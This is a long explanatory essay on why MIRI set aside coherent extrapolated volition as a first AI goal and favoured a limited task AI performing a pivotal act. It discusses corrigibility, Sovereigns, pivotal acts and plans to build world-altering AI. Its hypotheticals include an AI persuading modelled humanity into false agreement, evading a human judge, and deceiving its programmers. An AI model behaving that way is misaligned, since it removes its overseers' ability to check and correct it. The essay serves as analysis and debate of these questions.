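# Why MIRI postponed extrapolated volition rather than abandoning it

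## What extrapolated volition is and what it means to postpone it

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that it should do what humanity would want if people knew more, had thought further and understood themselves better. At first he meant this as the goal of the first such AI. Around 2014 to 2016, he and his colleagues concluded that CEV was too hard for a first attempt. They proposed starting with a more limited AI that would carry out one large task and remove the immediate danger, and leaving CEV until afterwards.

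Those colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013, and its original purpose was to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky realised within three years that getting such an AI to share human values, later called the alignment problem, would be a problem in its own right, and most of the research turned to that. MIRI now expects the leading companies to build smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved the alignment problem, and wants AI development to stop until someone does.

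Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, was MIRI's executive director until 2023, when he became its president, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nate Soares*. MIRI's *Our Team* lists him as the primary author of most of its mathematical research agenda. Rob Bensinger joined in 2013 and helps explain the institute's research and strategy to outsiders, according to MIRI's *Rob Bensinger*.

### From orange juice to humanity

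Yudkowsky introduces extrapolated volition with an example in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on Arbital, an online reference work for which he wrote much of the material on AI alignment. A friend asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that has lemonade but no orange juice. Most people would bring the lemonade, guessing that the friend would have asked for it had he known what was there. The person at the refrigerator takes a model of the friend's mind, changes what the friend knows, and works out what he would then want. That wish is the friend's extrapolated volition. It can differ from his spoken request and still be his own. If there were orange juice but it was poisonous, for example, bringing it would follow his request without helping him.

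Yudkowsky describes three ways to extrapolate a person's volition. The first is to give them more knowledge of the facts, as in the lemonade example. The second is to have them consider more arguments. Someone bent on revenge against the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. The third is to increase their self-knowledge. A man who believes he wants to outlaw green shoes out of the goodness of his heart might drop the campaign if he saw a printout of his own emotions and found mostly bitterness towards people who wear green shoes.

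The lemonade example makes the method look a little easier than it is, because the friend can immediately confirm the guess. The campaigner against green shoes would probably deny the diagnosis, and asking him will not settle whether it is right. Yudkowsky also includes a degree of self-control in self-knowledge. This is harder still, because somebody has to decide which part of a person ought to govern the rest, a question he leaves open. The 2004 wording, preserved in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* on LessWrong (a community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing), also had a social element, since it referred to what people would want if they "had grown up farther together".

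The extrapolated wishes of billions of people may conflict. Yudkowsky uses the word "coherent" to restrict the machine, which "should only act on the coherent parts", though the word is easy to mistake for a prediction that everybody would end up agreeing. Where people's wishes lead to several different places, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose among them. Nearly everyone, however extrapolated, would object to a machine that turned them into paperclips (the field's stock example of a worthless goal), so the AI prevents that. It leaves pizza toppings alone, because people might never agree on the best one.

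Agreement in this sense takes into account how strongly people care, so a few people who care intensely can outweigh many who barely mind. Yudkowsky infers that vegans would not need to take control of CEV for it to protect animals, because people would gain so little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence. Each person's preferences don't have to be consistent either. Someone may prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, but a helper can still let that person pick a topping and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

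People's extrapolated wishes might also fail to cohere. If they conflict in some area, Yudkowsky would have the AI ignore that area. If they appear to conflict everywhere, he blames the method, because a procedure that finds no shared wish to avoid being killed by a paperclip maximizer has probably construed people's wishes in a silly way. This makes the proposal hard to refute, since a bad result usually counts against the procedure rather than the idea. He acknowledges that a project working through a dozen definitions of CEV would probably stop at the first one whose remaining flaws its members could not see. He also allows that every reasonable construal might fail, in which case people would need some other notion of what it is to help.

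Extrapolated volition counts only the wishes of people now alive. Yudkowsky leaves out animals, the dead and any aliens because, he argues, the living can bring them in. If nearly everyone would care about animals on reflection, the AI will act on that, but including animals from the start could lock in a mistake. He also has a political reason. The living can protest against a project, and "everyone alive" is a simple line that rivals could agree on without a fight. A reader commenting under the Arbital entry doubted that this would avoid conflict. The reader argued that other people could propose weighting everyone by present influence, or counting all humans who have ever lived, and that equal weights would sharply reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator.

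### The Sovereign and the task AI

CEV is a goal, and an AI that pursued it would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a Sovereign. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes a Sovereign as a system with an open-ended mandate to act in the world, in pursuit of objectives that may be broad and very long-range. An AI running CEV would work out for itself what is good in the long term and then do it. An AI that set about filling the galaxies with paperclips would also be a Sovereign, so being a Sovereign doesn't make a system safe. Its safety depends on its goal, because its builders intend it to carry on without them. MIRI's *AGI ruin*, a revised edition of a list of dangers that Yudkowsky published in 2022, says that a CEV Sovereign has to want so exactly what people would want on reflection that it is safe even though it accepts no human attempt to stop it.

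A task AI, which Bostrom calls a "genie", carries out an order and then waits for the next one. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI able to work across many fields as people do) adds that each order must have a limited scope, so that a bounded amount of effort completes it. Told to paint one car pink, the AI paints that car and stops. People can check its plans beforehand and inspect the results before giving another order, which is part of why Yudkowsky thought it might be easier to make safe. Humans still have to work out where all this leads in a million years. A limited task can still require a very capable AI. Yudkowsky's examples include designing nanotechnology, machinery built at the scale of molecules.

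Giving an AI orders is of little use if it resists when people change their minds. A corrigible AI lets its operators correct it or shut it down, even if its goals are wrong. Engineers have to design for corrigibility because, as Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", so almost any task gives an AI a reason to stay switched on.

The task MIRI had in mind was a pivotal act, a single action large enough to stop anyone from destroying the world with a later AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act* uses the term a little more broadly, for anything that drastically improves the odds. Curing cancer would not count, but scanning fifty researchers' brains and running them at 10,000 times normal speed would, because it would give them about 27 years of work on alignment every day.

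Whoever attempts this faces what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try, the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill everyone, after which nobody can correct a mistake. He thinks practically all of the danger comes from this. He also thinks that with unlimited retries, people would learn within a hundred years which alignment ideas work.

### Final target, first target, and whose job it is

People arguing about CEV often conflate three claims: that it is the right final target, that it is the right first target, and that some particular group should implement it.

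That CEV is the right final target is a claim in moral philosophy. Yudkowsky describes CEV on Arbital as the ideal thing to do with an autonomous superintelligence, if its builders can trust themselves to align it perfectly on a very complicated goal. He bases this on a theory of what "right" means, in which a person who asks what is right is asking what an idealized version of himself would want. CEV is attractive partly because people with different moral views could accept it before knowing what it recommends. Yudkowsky compares them to two physicists whose beliefs about the mass of an electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept an AI built with the other's figure or a compromise between them, but both might agree to an AI that follows the rules of evidence. The comparison makes the case for CEV look stronger than it is, because an electron has one mass, and Yudkowsky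 himself thinks it unlikely that all humans are implicitly asking the same moral question. He falls back on the argument that before anyone has computed an answer, people have no good grounds for telling others to extrapolate their own volition alone.

Whether CEV is the right first target is a question of engineering and timing. Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that it isn't, because the goal is too complicated and the AI would be too independent for anyone's first attempt. He suggests CEV for a project's second AI, which people could agree in advance to try once a task AI had got them out of immediate danger.

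Postponing CEV means still believing that it is the right final target but no longer planning to aim the first AI at it. Abandoning it would mean giving up the final target as well. MIRI could have chosen a task AI as the first AI in either case, so that choice does not by itself show whether it postponed CEV or abandoned it. The evidence has to come from what people at MIRI wrote about the period after the danger had passed.

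In principle, it should hardly matter who carries out CEV, because if it works, the result depends on humanity's extrapolated wishes and not on the builders. Soares has argued along these lines that "it shouldn't matter who does the job", a remark quoted in *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a comment on one of his essays. In practice, the builders' honesty and competence matter because they control the machine. Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks who write a CEV mechanism, look at its output before they run it, and recoil because it contains so few glorious deaths in battle. If they look, they may be tempted to overrule the result, but if they refuse to look, an unforeseen fault may turn their world into paperclips. The group that runs CEV therefore has to be willing to leave alone a result it dislikes and able to recognise one that is broken.

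In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares would prefer that a competent worldwide collaboration steer the arrival of AGI. Since none exists, he thinks preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever is in a position to do it. That argument is about who performs a pivotal act, and it does not entitle those people to decide the long-run future according to their own opinions.

MIRI has changed its view several times on who should implement CEV. In its early years the institute hoped to build the AI itself. The Arbital entry describes a project agreeing on CEV for its second AI, and in another passage Alice, Bob and Carol agree now on what Dennis and Evelyn should do with a later AI. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the entry agreeing with Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, that under one bargaining rule for combining people's wishes, a spiteful one per cent of the population could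 take the whole future from everybody else. He also wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing anyways", even if they had a long time to deliberate. By baseline humans he means people of present-day intelligence, which includes everyone at MIRI. He did not withdraw CEV as the ideal in that note. Whether MIRI still saw CEV as the endpoint and whom it expected to implement it are therefore separate questions, and both need to be answered for each period since 2004.

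## 2001 to 2013: extrapolated volition as the goal of the first AI

Yudkowsky believed that an AI's builders should not choose its final goal themselves, some years before he had a procedure for avoiding the choice. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a design document, he used "Friendly AI" for an AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He wrote that a perfect one would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. If a later researcher found a better philosophy to build on, the AI would redesign itself to fit. He presented this as an ideal to picture before anyone knew what compromises the engineering would require.

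Yudkowsky hoped that the first Friendly AI would become a "Transition Guide", a smarter-than-human mind that would have to decide how much of the future it should determine. He expected it to make itself a kind of operating system for the solar system. If many superintelligences each governed a territory, he argued, sooner or later one would attack the rest, or torture its inhabitants behind defences that nobody could break. One underlying system could prevent both. But the operating system role was only his prediction. The AI would decide its role from its moral principles and the facts, and its programmers would have no say.

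That left open where the moral principles would come from. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper proposed CEV as an answer to the question of what a Friendly AI should want. In it, he admitted that he had earlier avoided this question by working instead on how to structure the AI's goals.

### A process that could replace itself

Yudkowsky first called the proposal "Collective Volition", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He presented CEV as an "initial dynamic", the process that the programmers write and the AI runs first. Its main job is to work out what code humanity would want to run if people knew more and had thought further. The answer might be a better way of extrapolating volition, a constitution, a legislature or no AI at all, in which case the system would shut itself down. Yudkowsky thought that a world run by CEV would be a "Nice Place To Live", but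 he did not expect people to use it for ever, and he considered it final only because the builders would not have to choose anything after it.

This makes the programmers' job easier. They need a first version that is good enough to produce a sensible answer to the question, and they can tinker with it for years beforehand. It also explains why CEV pools everyone's wishes from the start. Some readers had asked why the AI should not follow each person's own volition instead. Yudkowsky replied that a collective process can decide to hand power to individuals, but separate individuals have no way to rewrite the rules by which they interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. He gave the example of a six-month-old. An AI that extrapolated the baby's mind in isolation might turn the child into a strange super-infant, because the parents, not the baby, expect the child to become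 an adult.

The argument depends on the first version being able to detect its own faults. Yudkowsky did not mind that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different end results, each the best by its own standard, as long as people ended up somewhere nice. But a fault in the starting process could also distort its judgement of what humanity would want instead, and the AI would then carry the fault through every rewrite.

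Yudkowsky expected the paper, which dates from May 2004, to stay current until late June, but he then added a note that it had lasted two days. The part he withdrew was a set of rules about how much agreement the AI needs before it acts, based on three measures. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is. Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would not want a banana if he had one and would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now. As any of these increased, the AI's permission to make things happen shrank much faster than its permission to prevent things. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow, the rules meant that the AI should not fill the world with cheesecake but should probably stop people from destroying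 the cheesecake they have.

Two days later he decided that he had been confusing the initial dynamic with the Nice Place To Live, and that these rules belonged only to the latter. An AI that needs broad agreement before it does anything new also needs broad agreement before it changes itself, so humanity might never get away from the programmers' first attempt. He now thought that a strong enough result might need to be able to rewrite the process outright, without a compromise. The change made the design somewhat less cautious, because the rules he moved had made the AI quicker to refrain than to act. He kept the idea of extrapolating humanity's volition, but warned that he might scrap that too in 2005.

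### Off switches and steering wheels

Yudkowsky wanted the programmers to have no larger vote than anyone else. He defended this with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build such an AI and afraid of getting it wrong. An outsider would advise them not to trust their present beliefs, to extrapolate what they would want if they knew more, and to include the whole world. They would want to give the same advice to an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence, because they could hardly expect him to accept "include only Islam". Yudkowsky therefore took the advice himself. The argument can persuade only people who already fear that they are mistaken, which he acknowledged by setting aside anyone who just wants to own the world. He did not know whether two careful projects would still have something to fight over.

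Until the launch, the programmers could stop CEV if they did not want to be part of what it was going to do. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," Yudkowsky wrote in the 2004 paper. After stopping it, they could try another definition, such as extrapolating an idealized generic human with a push towards altruism. He allowed them about three attempts, because a team that went through sixteen definitions in search of a good one would itself be choosing the outcome. He equated three attempts with 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three).

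Yudkowsky also considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The idea made him uneasy because a judge from the present might recoil from a better future, as the ancient Greeks do in his later example. But he was unwilling to launch the AI without a check, because CEV could go badly even if it worked as designed. If only a fifth of humanity cared about fairness, for example, the other four-fifths might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He refused to add a bill of rights to prevent this, because he thought that programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. The only protection left was the Last Judge, or whatever other test a finished theory might require, and that protection would end at launch.

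Yudkowsky thought the hardest part of the work was designing any framework for goals that would not wipe out humanity by default. An AI that learned to make humans smile, for instance, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He considered it moderately difficult to choose something nice for the AI to do, which is the problem CEV addresses, and relatively straightforward in theory to keep a goal stable while an AI rewrites its own code. Still, he conceded that some of his problems with CEV might be impossible or ill-defined. One was how to predict what a person would want without running a simulation so detailed that it was itself a person. Humanity's wishes might also be too unpredictable to extrapolate, in which case the AI would have to call a programmer or shut down, and never guess.

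In the paper, a reader asked why humanity should not improve itself instead of relying on a machine. Yudkowsky answered that CEV would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". He guessed that people would want it to provide emergency first aid to civilization and leave the rest of the work to them. So in 2004, the first AI was meant both to end the immediate danger and to find out what humanity wanted next. MIRI separated these two jobs when it turned to a task AI, around 2014 to 2016.

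### Who was going to build it

In the same answer, Yudkowsky told the reader to assign the moral responsibility for the fix to the Singularity Institute and its donors. Timelines records that the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 the institute started work on Flare, a programming language to help build such an AI, and cancelled the project in 2003. In a recorded talk that was online by 2011, Yudkowsky described his job as working out how to build a friendly AI and then building it, and said that "someone has to do it" and that "'someone' is us".

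The obvious alternative was to have governments control the technology. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard called it a fundamental error to overlook the political process. He was objecting to Yudkowsky's prediction that Congress, if it ever regulated AI, would adopt something completely unworkable. Yudkowsky argued more fully in a 2008 book chapter that a hundred million dollars is hard to raise but vastly easier to get than a global political change, so a plan that a small group can carry out is usually more plausible. MIRI's judgement is now nearly the opposite, and it wants AI development to stop everywhere.

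The wording of the official purpose softened over time. From 2007 the purpose was to develop safe AGI and to support a research community, and from 2010 it was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI. The 2013 bylaws listed research, public awareness and advice first, and then added that MIRI would, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director, explained in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that the phrase was a compromise. Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or a functional equivalent, building the AI. Muehlhauser hoped that this would never be necessary, and he noted that few people thought a nonprofit had much chance of building it first.

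The compromise was about who would build the AI, and the goal seems to have stayed the same. In 2004, Yudkowsky used "humane" to describe what people wish they were, as distinct from what they are. Muehlhauser's phrase "humane, stable goals" reads like a short description of CEV, although he did not mention CEV by name.

In October 2013 the two men discussed their plans with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and with Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky says that civilization isn't handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". He adds that the work doesn't have to happen in MIRI's basement, but that the project would need, from the start, a level of concern far beyond that of any existing AI project. He had never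 had much hope that MIRI could bring a set of results to somebody else's nearly finished AGI and make it safe. In principle another organisation could have run the project, but it would have had to be very much like MIRI.

In late 2025, Wei Dai and Oliver Habryka disagreed about whether all this amounted to a plan. Dai, a computer engineer who had argued with Yudkowsky about the matter since 2004, wrote that MIRI had planned to build a Friendly AI to take over the world. Habryka, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, did not recognise that description. He saw an enormous moral difference between trying to take over the world and advising people who were going to build powerful AI anyway, though he could not rule out that MIRI had also meant to build it. Dai replied that he was talking about a time before Habryka knew the institute. He changed his wording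 to a "world-altering" AI and dated the plan to around 2013. He guessed that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was the keenest to be personally involved.

The record supports Dai for the early years. The organisation told the tax authorities that it existed to create a Friendly AI, and its founder said on camera that "someone is us", so it planned to build one itself. The evidence for 2013 is weaker because the director and the founder disagreed. It is harder to judge whether the plan was to "take over the world". An AI running CEV would have had power over everybody. Its programmers meant to keep none of that power for themselves, but this might not have reassured people who had never agreed to the project.

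### Dai's case against the plan

Dai thinks the plan was bad even if alignment was easy. A defender could say the attempt was reasonable because alignment might still have proved easy in 2004 or 2013, but Dai's objection doesn't depend on alignment being hard. He objects that a small team would have been "rolling their own metaethics", that is, putting its own theory of what moral claims mean into an AI while most professional philosophers might still have rejected that theory. Dai recalled that Yudkowsky once said he would not flinch from trying to solve all the philosophical problems himself. Dai asked him at the time how the rest of the team would catch his mistakes if he was its only philosopher.

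CEV is a partial answer to this, because it leaves most moral questions to humanity. The programmers would still have to decide whose wishes count, what it means to know more, and how to combine the results. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in 2004, writing, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He relied on the process to correct a poor first choice, which works only if that choice doesn't prevent the process from detecting the error.

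Dai's second worry was about problems that a team would not see at all, which he calls illegible. He compared the situation to cryptography, where researchers publish security proofs for their algorithms and a whole field has every incentive to find the flaws. Even so, some widely used algorithms have turned out to be insecure years later, because a proof rested on a false assumption about what an attacker could do. A few people working quickly and in secret on a much less well understood problem would probably miss more. Yudkowsky had sounded more confident in 2013. He told Open Philanthropy's group that a team able to reach a 90 per cent guarantee for such a complicated system could very probably push it to 99.99999 per cent, though he did not believe that statistical testing alone would get it even to 90. That may be true of a sound guarantee, but it does not address Dai's worry that a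 team could wrongly believe it had one.

He also objected that the builders would have held enormous power, that the rest of the world had no particular reason to trust them, and that their example may have encouraged competitors. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who took the other side partly as a devil's advocate, replied that Yudkowsky had influenced Legg by publicising AI, and could have given talks without trying to build anything. Byrnes also doubted that DeepMind's founders had ever regarded MIRI as a rival.

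Byrnes also thought that Dai was attacking a claim nobody had made. As he understood it, the case for the plan had always been that it was very bad but every other plan was worse. An international project would also be devising its own metaethics, and its leading staff would be in a position to seize power too. Another participant, who had entered the field around 2011, would have accepted a team that built nothing unless its solution survived comprehensive scrutiny. Dai partly agreed, if scrutiny meant thousands of first-rate researchers working for years or decades, but he pointed out that MIRI's need for speed and secrecy ruled that out. Dai's argument is the stronger one, because a promise not to launch without a solution protects nobody if the people who make the promise are the only ones who check the solution.

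### Smarter people first

Byrnes was right, however, that a list of faults does not settle the matter without an alternative. Dai had proposed one in 2004, suggesting that the institute might do more good by drawing attention to the dangers of unsafe AI and preparing for ways to increase human intelligence. In a later version, cloning or embryo selection would produce many more people of the highest ability, while others tried to delay AI until those children had grown up and could work on the problem. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had already listed human enhancement among the routes to superhuman intelligence in 1993. Around 2011, Justin Shovelain shared with about two dozen people a paper arguing that enhancement should come first, and he told Dai that most of them agreed or nearly did.

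Yudkowsky had already considered enhancement and tentatively rejected it. He gave reasons for doubting that it was both easier and safer than Friendly AI and powerful enough to matter. But he was not confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer either, and said that if a better technique turned up, "I may switch jobs". Dai suspects that this rejection, together with Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for building the AI directly, discouraged people who deferred to him on strategy, though he admits that he has no direct evidence. The participant who entered the field around 2011, however, had always thought Yudkowsky favoured enhancement, and had met people who neglected it because they assumed that MIRI was already working on it.

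Byrnes doubted that enhancement would help. He pointed out that today's geniuses have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI, and that more of them would probably speed up both kinds of research and lead to the same outcome sooner. Parents might in principle select for good judgement as well as intelligence, but nobody yet knows how to do that, and he saw no reason to expect them to choose the traits that would reduce the danger. Dai's version addresses the first point by trying to hold AI back while the children grow up, so it depends on a delay of decades. Such a delay would take the kind of global political change that Yudkowsky, in 2008, thought very hard to obtain. MIRI has since come to hope for both the delay and the enhancement.

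## 2014 to 2016: why extrapolated volition was judged too hard for a first attempt

Wei Dai thought building CEV would have been a bad plan even if alignment had been easy, whereas Yudkowsky stopped recommending it as a first project because he expected alignment to be hard. In his Arbital entry on CEV, probably written by the middle of 2016, he called it "way too challenging" for any project's first try at machine intelligence. His reasons were that an AI running CEV would have an open-ended mission, that the goal refers to itself, and that the words defining it already contain value judgements.

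### An AI with no stopping point

A task AI stops when it has finished its job, such as painting a car pink, but an AI running CEV would keep acting for as long as humanity had a future to look after, with no human choosing its next step. In his Arbital entry on task AIs, Yudkowsky explains why this second kind of AI, called a Sovereign, is harder to build safely. People can limit a task AI to the power its job requires, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. A task AI also needs less explained to it. Telling an AI how to cure cancer without killing the patients or causing some other harm would be difficult, but it would take much less explaining than the whole of human values.

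This argument counts against any Sovereign, whatever its goal. Yudkowsky was not certain of it. In a discussion under the entry, he compared an AI that takes short-term orders and lets people check its plans with an AI that runs CEV and decides by itself what is good in the long term. He thought it more likely than not that the second would be much harder to build, and that its makers would find it harder to know they had succeeded. But he also thought it possible that almost all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify and in keeping its goal stable, in which case CEV would add only about 1 per cent to the work.

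In that case, a team able to build a safe task AI could build CEV almost as easily, and would gain little by postponing it. Waiting still looks sensible under this uncertainty, if people are able to wait, because an unnecessary delay loses some time, whereas trying CEV too early may kill everyone.

### A goal that refers to itself

Yudkowsky's second reason is that CEV is a weird goal and involves recursion. He doesn't explain the recursion, but the 2004 design contains at least two kinds. According to LessWrong's summary of CEV, the AI would predict what an idealized humanity would want, repeat the prediction, and look for the wishes that converge. The definition also refers to what people would want if they had grown up together for longer. What Anna would want therefore depends partly on what she would have learned from Ben, which depends on what he would have learned from her. The AI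 has to repeat this loop until the answers settle, if they ever do. Humanity might also want a different process, in which case the AI would have to replace the one that produced that answer.

Recursion is routine in programming, and a programmer who uses it to sort a list can check afterwards that the list is in order. Extrapolated volition can't be checked this way, because nobody has a list of humanity's extrapolated wishes to compare with the AI's answer. A small mistake in one round also becomes part of the input to the next.

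Even reading the output might be unsafe, because, as Yudkowsky warns on Arbital, a predicted future could contain things that hack the mind of anyone who looks at it. He suggests a harsher version of the Last Judge from his 2004 paper. One volunteer would look at the output and return a 1 to proceed or a 0 to stop, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that nothing else gets out. This might protect the programmers, and would reduce their temptation to adjust the future to their taste. But it would be nearly useless for finding faults, because after a 0 the programmers would know that CEV had gone wrong but not why.

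### Words that already contain values

To extrapolate the friend who wanted orange juice, we only need to add the fact that there is none in the refrigerator. That takes no theory of what is good for him. Adding everything a superintelligence knows is harder, because somebody has to decide in what order he learns it, how to present it to him, and what to do if the knowledge drives him mad. Few people would want to follow the advice of a mad version of themselves, even if it knew far more than they do.

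The AI can't avoid the problem by predicting what civilization will think in a thousand years. Yudkowsky points out that the AI would itself influence the result. If it did nothing, people might accidentally put themselves into permanent bliss while trying to modify their own brains, and their opinions would have changed without improving. He would count only certain kinds of change, such as those from new facts, more arguments or better self-understanding. To apply that rule, an AI would need to distinguish a person who has learned something from one who has been manipulated, which depends on what a healthy mind is like.

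Nobody knows how to write these distinctions down as a formula, so Yudkowsky imagines building CEV in layers. The bottom layer is a system that learns goals from people. The next layer is an agent that does what its makers know they mean, even if their words are imprecise. He thinks this agent is too complicated to specify by hand, so it has to be built on a system that can learn. Its makers would then tell the agent to carry out CEV, and it would work out what they meant by "know more" and "extrapolate".

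Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* shows how much this requires of the agent. The entry ranks AIs by how well they understand the people giving them orders, and Yudkowsky's example is an order to cure a patient's cancer. An AI with no understanding of human intentions might propose a plan that removes the cancer and kills the patient, and people would have to veto it. An AI with a general notion of human health would plan to seal any blood vessels it cut. A better one would also model what people believe, and could tell them that it expected a different result from the operation than they did. The agent in the middle of the hierarchy can also predict people's behaviour well enough to guess that they want the cancer cured because they care about the patient.

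The next level is an AI that notices when further knowledge might change the user's mind. Yudkowsky says it should warn the user rather than act on its guess, unless people trust its model of them a great deal. CEV comes at the top, where the AI does what it thinks people would have told it to do if they had been as intelligent as it is. The step from warning people to acting for them is probably the most dangerous, because the AI no longer lets people correct a mistaken guess about what they would want before acting on it.

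A mistake in the bottom layer could reach the top unnoticed. Suppose the trainers want to teach the system what it means for a person to understand an argument. They show it thousands of recorded conversations, and in nearly all of them the people who understood the argument ended up agreeing with it. The system learns to treat agreement as understanding, and the trainers don't notice because the two go together in all their tests. They then tell the agent above it to work out what people would want after considering more arguments. Using the learned concept, the agent picks the arguments most likely to persuade people. When it applies those arguments to its models of eight billion people, the modeled people come to agree about a great deal because the agent has persuaded them all of the same things.

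CEV acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree, so this mistake would look like a success, with the upper layers working as designed. A human judge might not catch it either, since the AI would probably defend the result with the same winning arguments. Yudkowsky adds that the layers would last only until the AI first rewrote itself. After that, the mistake could be part of the new design, and repairing the original learning system would no longer help.

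A task AI might need the same two lower layers, so they do not by themselves count against CEV. But if a task AI misunderstood its orders, the mistake might show up in its plan for one operation on one patient, which a doctor could read. Yudkowsky worries that people would stop checking even a task AI once it had been right often enough. They might stop when it was right 99 per cent of the time, even though they needed 99.999999 per cent. With CEV, nobody would be checking the AI's decisions at all, and it would make far more than a hundred of them.

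He also thinks that a very accurate model of human psychology would help an AI with some other fault deceive its programmers. CEV needs a more accurate model than anything below it on the scale, so its builders would face the most serious form of that risk.

### How far away AGI would have to be

Yudkowsky thought CEV might be a good first target only if two conditions both held. The concept would have to turn out to be formally simpler than it seemed, and AGI would have to be unusually far away, so that people could do a great deal of safety work in advance.

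Yudkowsky then wrote that if AGI was 20 years away or less, it seemed wiser to think in terms of a task AI performing some relatively simple pivotal act. He gave no calculation for the number, which is best read as a rule of thumb about how long the missing work would take, not as a forecast of when AGI would arrive. Somebody who expected AGI in 2080 could have accepted all of his reasoning about the difficulty of CEV and still seen some hope of being ready to attempt CEV with the first AGI.

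Many leading AI researchers now expect AGI within a few years. Even if it arrives a decade later than they expect, under the 20-year rule they should still start with a task AI.

### A target for the second AI

The argument is about what a team can manage on its first attempt, with little time and no second chance, and is not an objection to CEV as the final target. In the introduction to the same entry, Yudkowsky writes that everyone inside a project might agree on CEV as "an acceptable mutual target for their second AI". Later he uses CEV to settle what people can "all agree in advance" to attempt once a task AI has removed the immediate danger.

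The word "might" makes this a fairly weak commitment, and the passage doesn't require MIRI or anyone else to build a second AI. Still, it would have been strange for Yudkowsky to recommend that people agree on CEV as the endpoint if he had given up on it. These passages are the most direct evidence from the period that he was postponing it.

Yudkowsky's example of the two physicists with different figures for the electron's mass shows why such an agreement should come early. Each can accept an AI that follows the rules of evidence because he expects it to prove him right. Yudkowsky notes that the agreement is easier to reach before the AI has produced an answer, or if it never tells them the answer. Once one of them learns that the AI's answer supports the other's figure, he has a reason to back out.

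The same goes for people who disagree about what is good, so it makes sense for them to settle on CEV before the first AI exists, even if nobody will try to build it until much later. Yudkowsky suggests that people could also set up commitments, or checks and balances, to make sure whoever is in charge later still works on CEV, but he doesn't say what these would be. That is a large gap, because the people in charge later would have a task AI powerful enough to perform a pivotal act, and they might not keep an old promise.

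The people who pay for the project may also hesitate because most of humanity might choose something they would reject. Yudkowsky imagines a case in which 90 per cent of humanity, however carefully extrapolated, would choose a world where they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. The project's funders and builders are in the other 10 per cent. He proposes giving these contributors a veto. The AI would first extrapolate everyone, then the contributors alone, weighted by how much each had contributed. The second extrapolation could only approve or reject the result of the first.

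If the contributors rejected the result of the first extrapolation, the AI would extrapolate everyone's volition again, leaving out any part of their thinking that would ignore the welfare of others if given unchecked power. The contributors would then vote again, and if they still said no, the AI would shut down safely. Throughout, the AI would have to remove any worry about the coming vote from its models of people, since otherwise the vote could influence the wishes the contributors were supposed to judge.

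The veto might make the bargain easier for a funder to accept, but it makes the program even harder to write. This is a good reason to separate agreeing on the goal from building the program. People can agree in one sentence to do what humanity would want on reflection, but the program that does it might need two rounds of extrapolation, two votes and a method for deleting selected worries from simulated minds.

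One reader commenting under the entry doubted that the sentence would win much agreement. A defender of CEV could reply that superintelligence will make everyone so rich that nobody needs to fight over shares. The reader accepted this for people who only want happy, normal lives, but argued that many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and that those wishes compete for resources. A reply referred the reader to the passages about the veto and about including everyone, but predicted that the reader would not find them satisfying. The objection seems right as far as it goes. CEV would probably appeal most to people who already doubt their own moral opinions, and those may not be the people with the most power.

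If MIRI had dropped CEV altogether, the early agreement would have been even weaker, because MIRI would have been asking rivals to accept a task AI with nothing settled about what came next. Bob could reasonably fear that Alice, whose team controlled the AI, would use the time before that was settled to shape the future as she liked. He would then have a reason to build his own AI first, or to insist that the first one pursue his goals directly. Alice could promise to decide fairly later, but by then everyone would know who held the power and would bargain accordingly. The agreement doesn't have to be about CEV. Any later procedure that people could accept in advance would reassure Bob to some extent, but someone would have to propose it.

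### Dating the change

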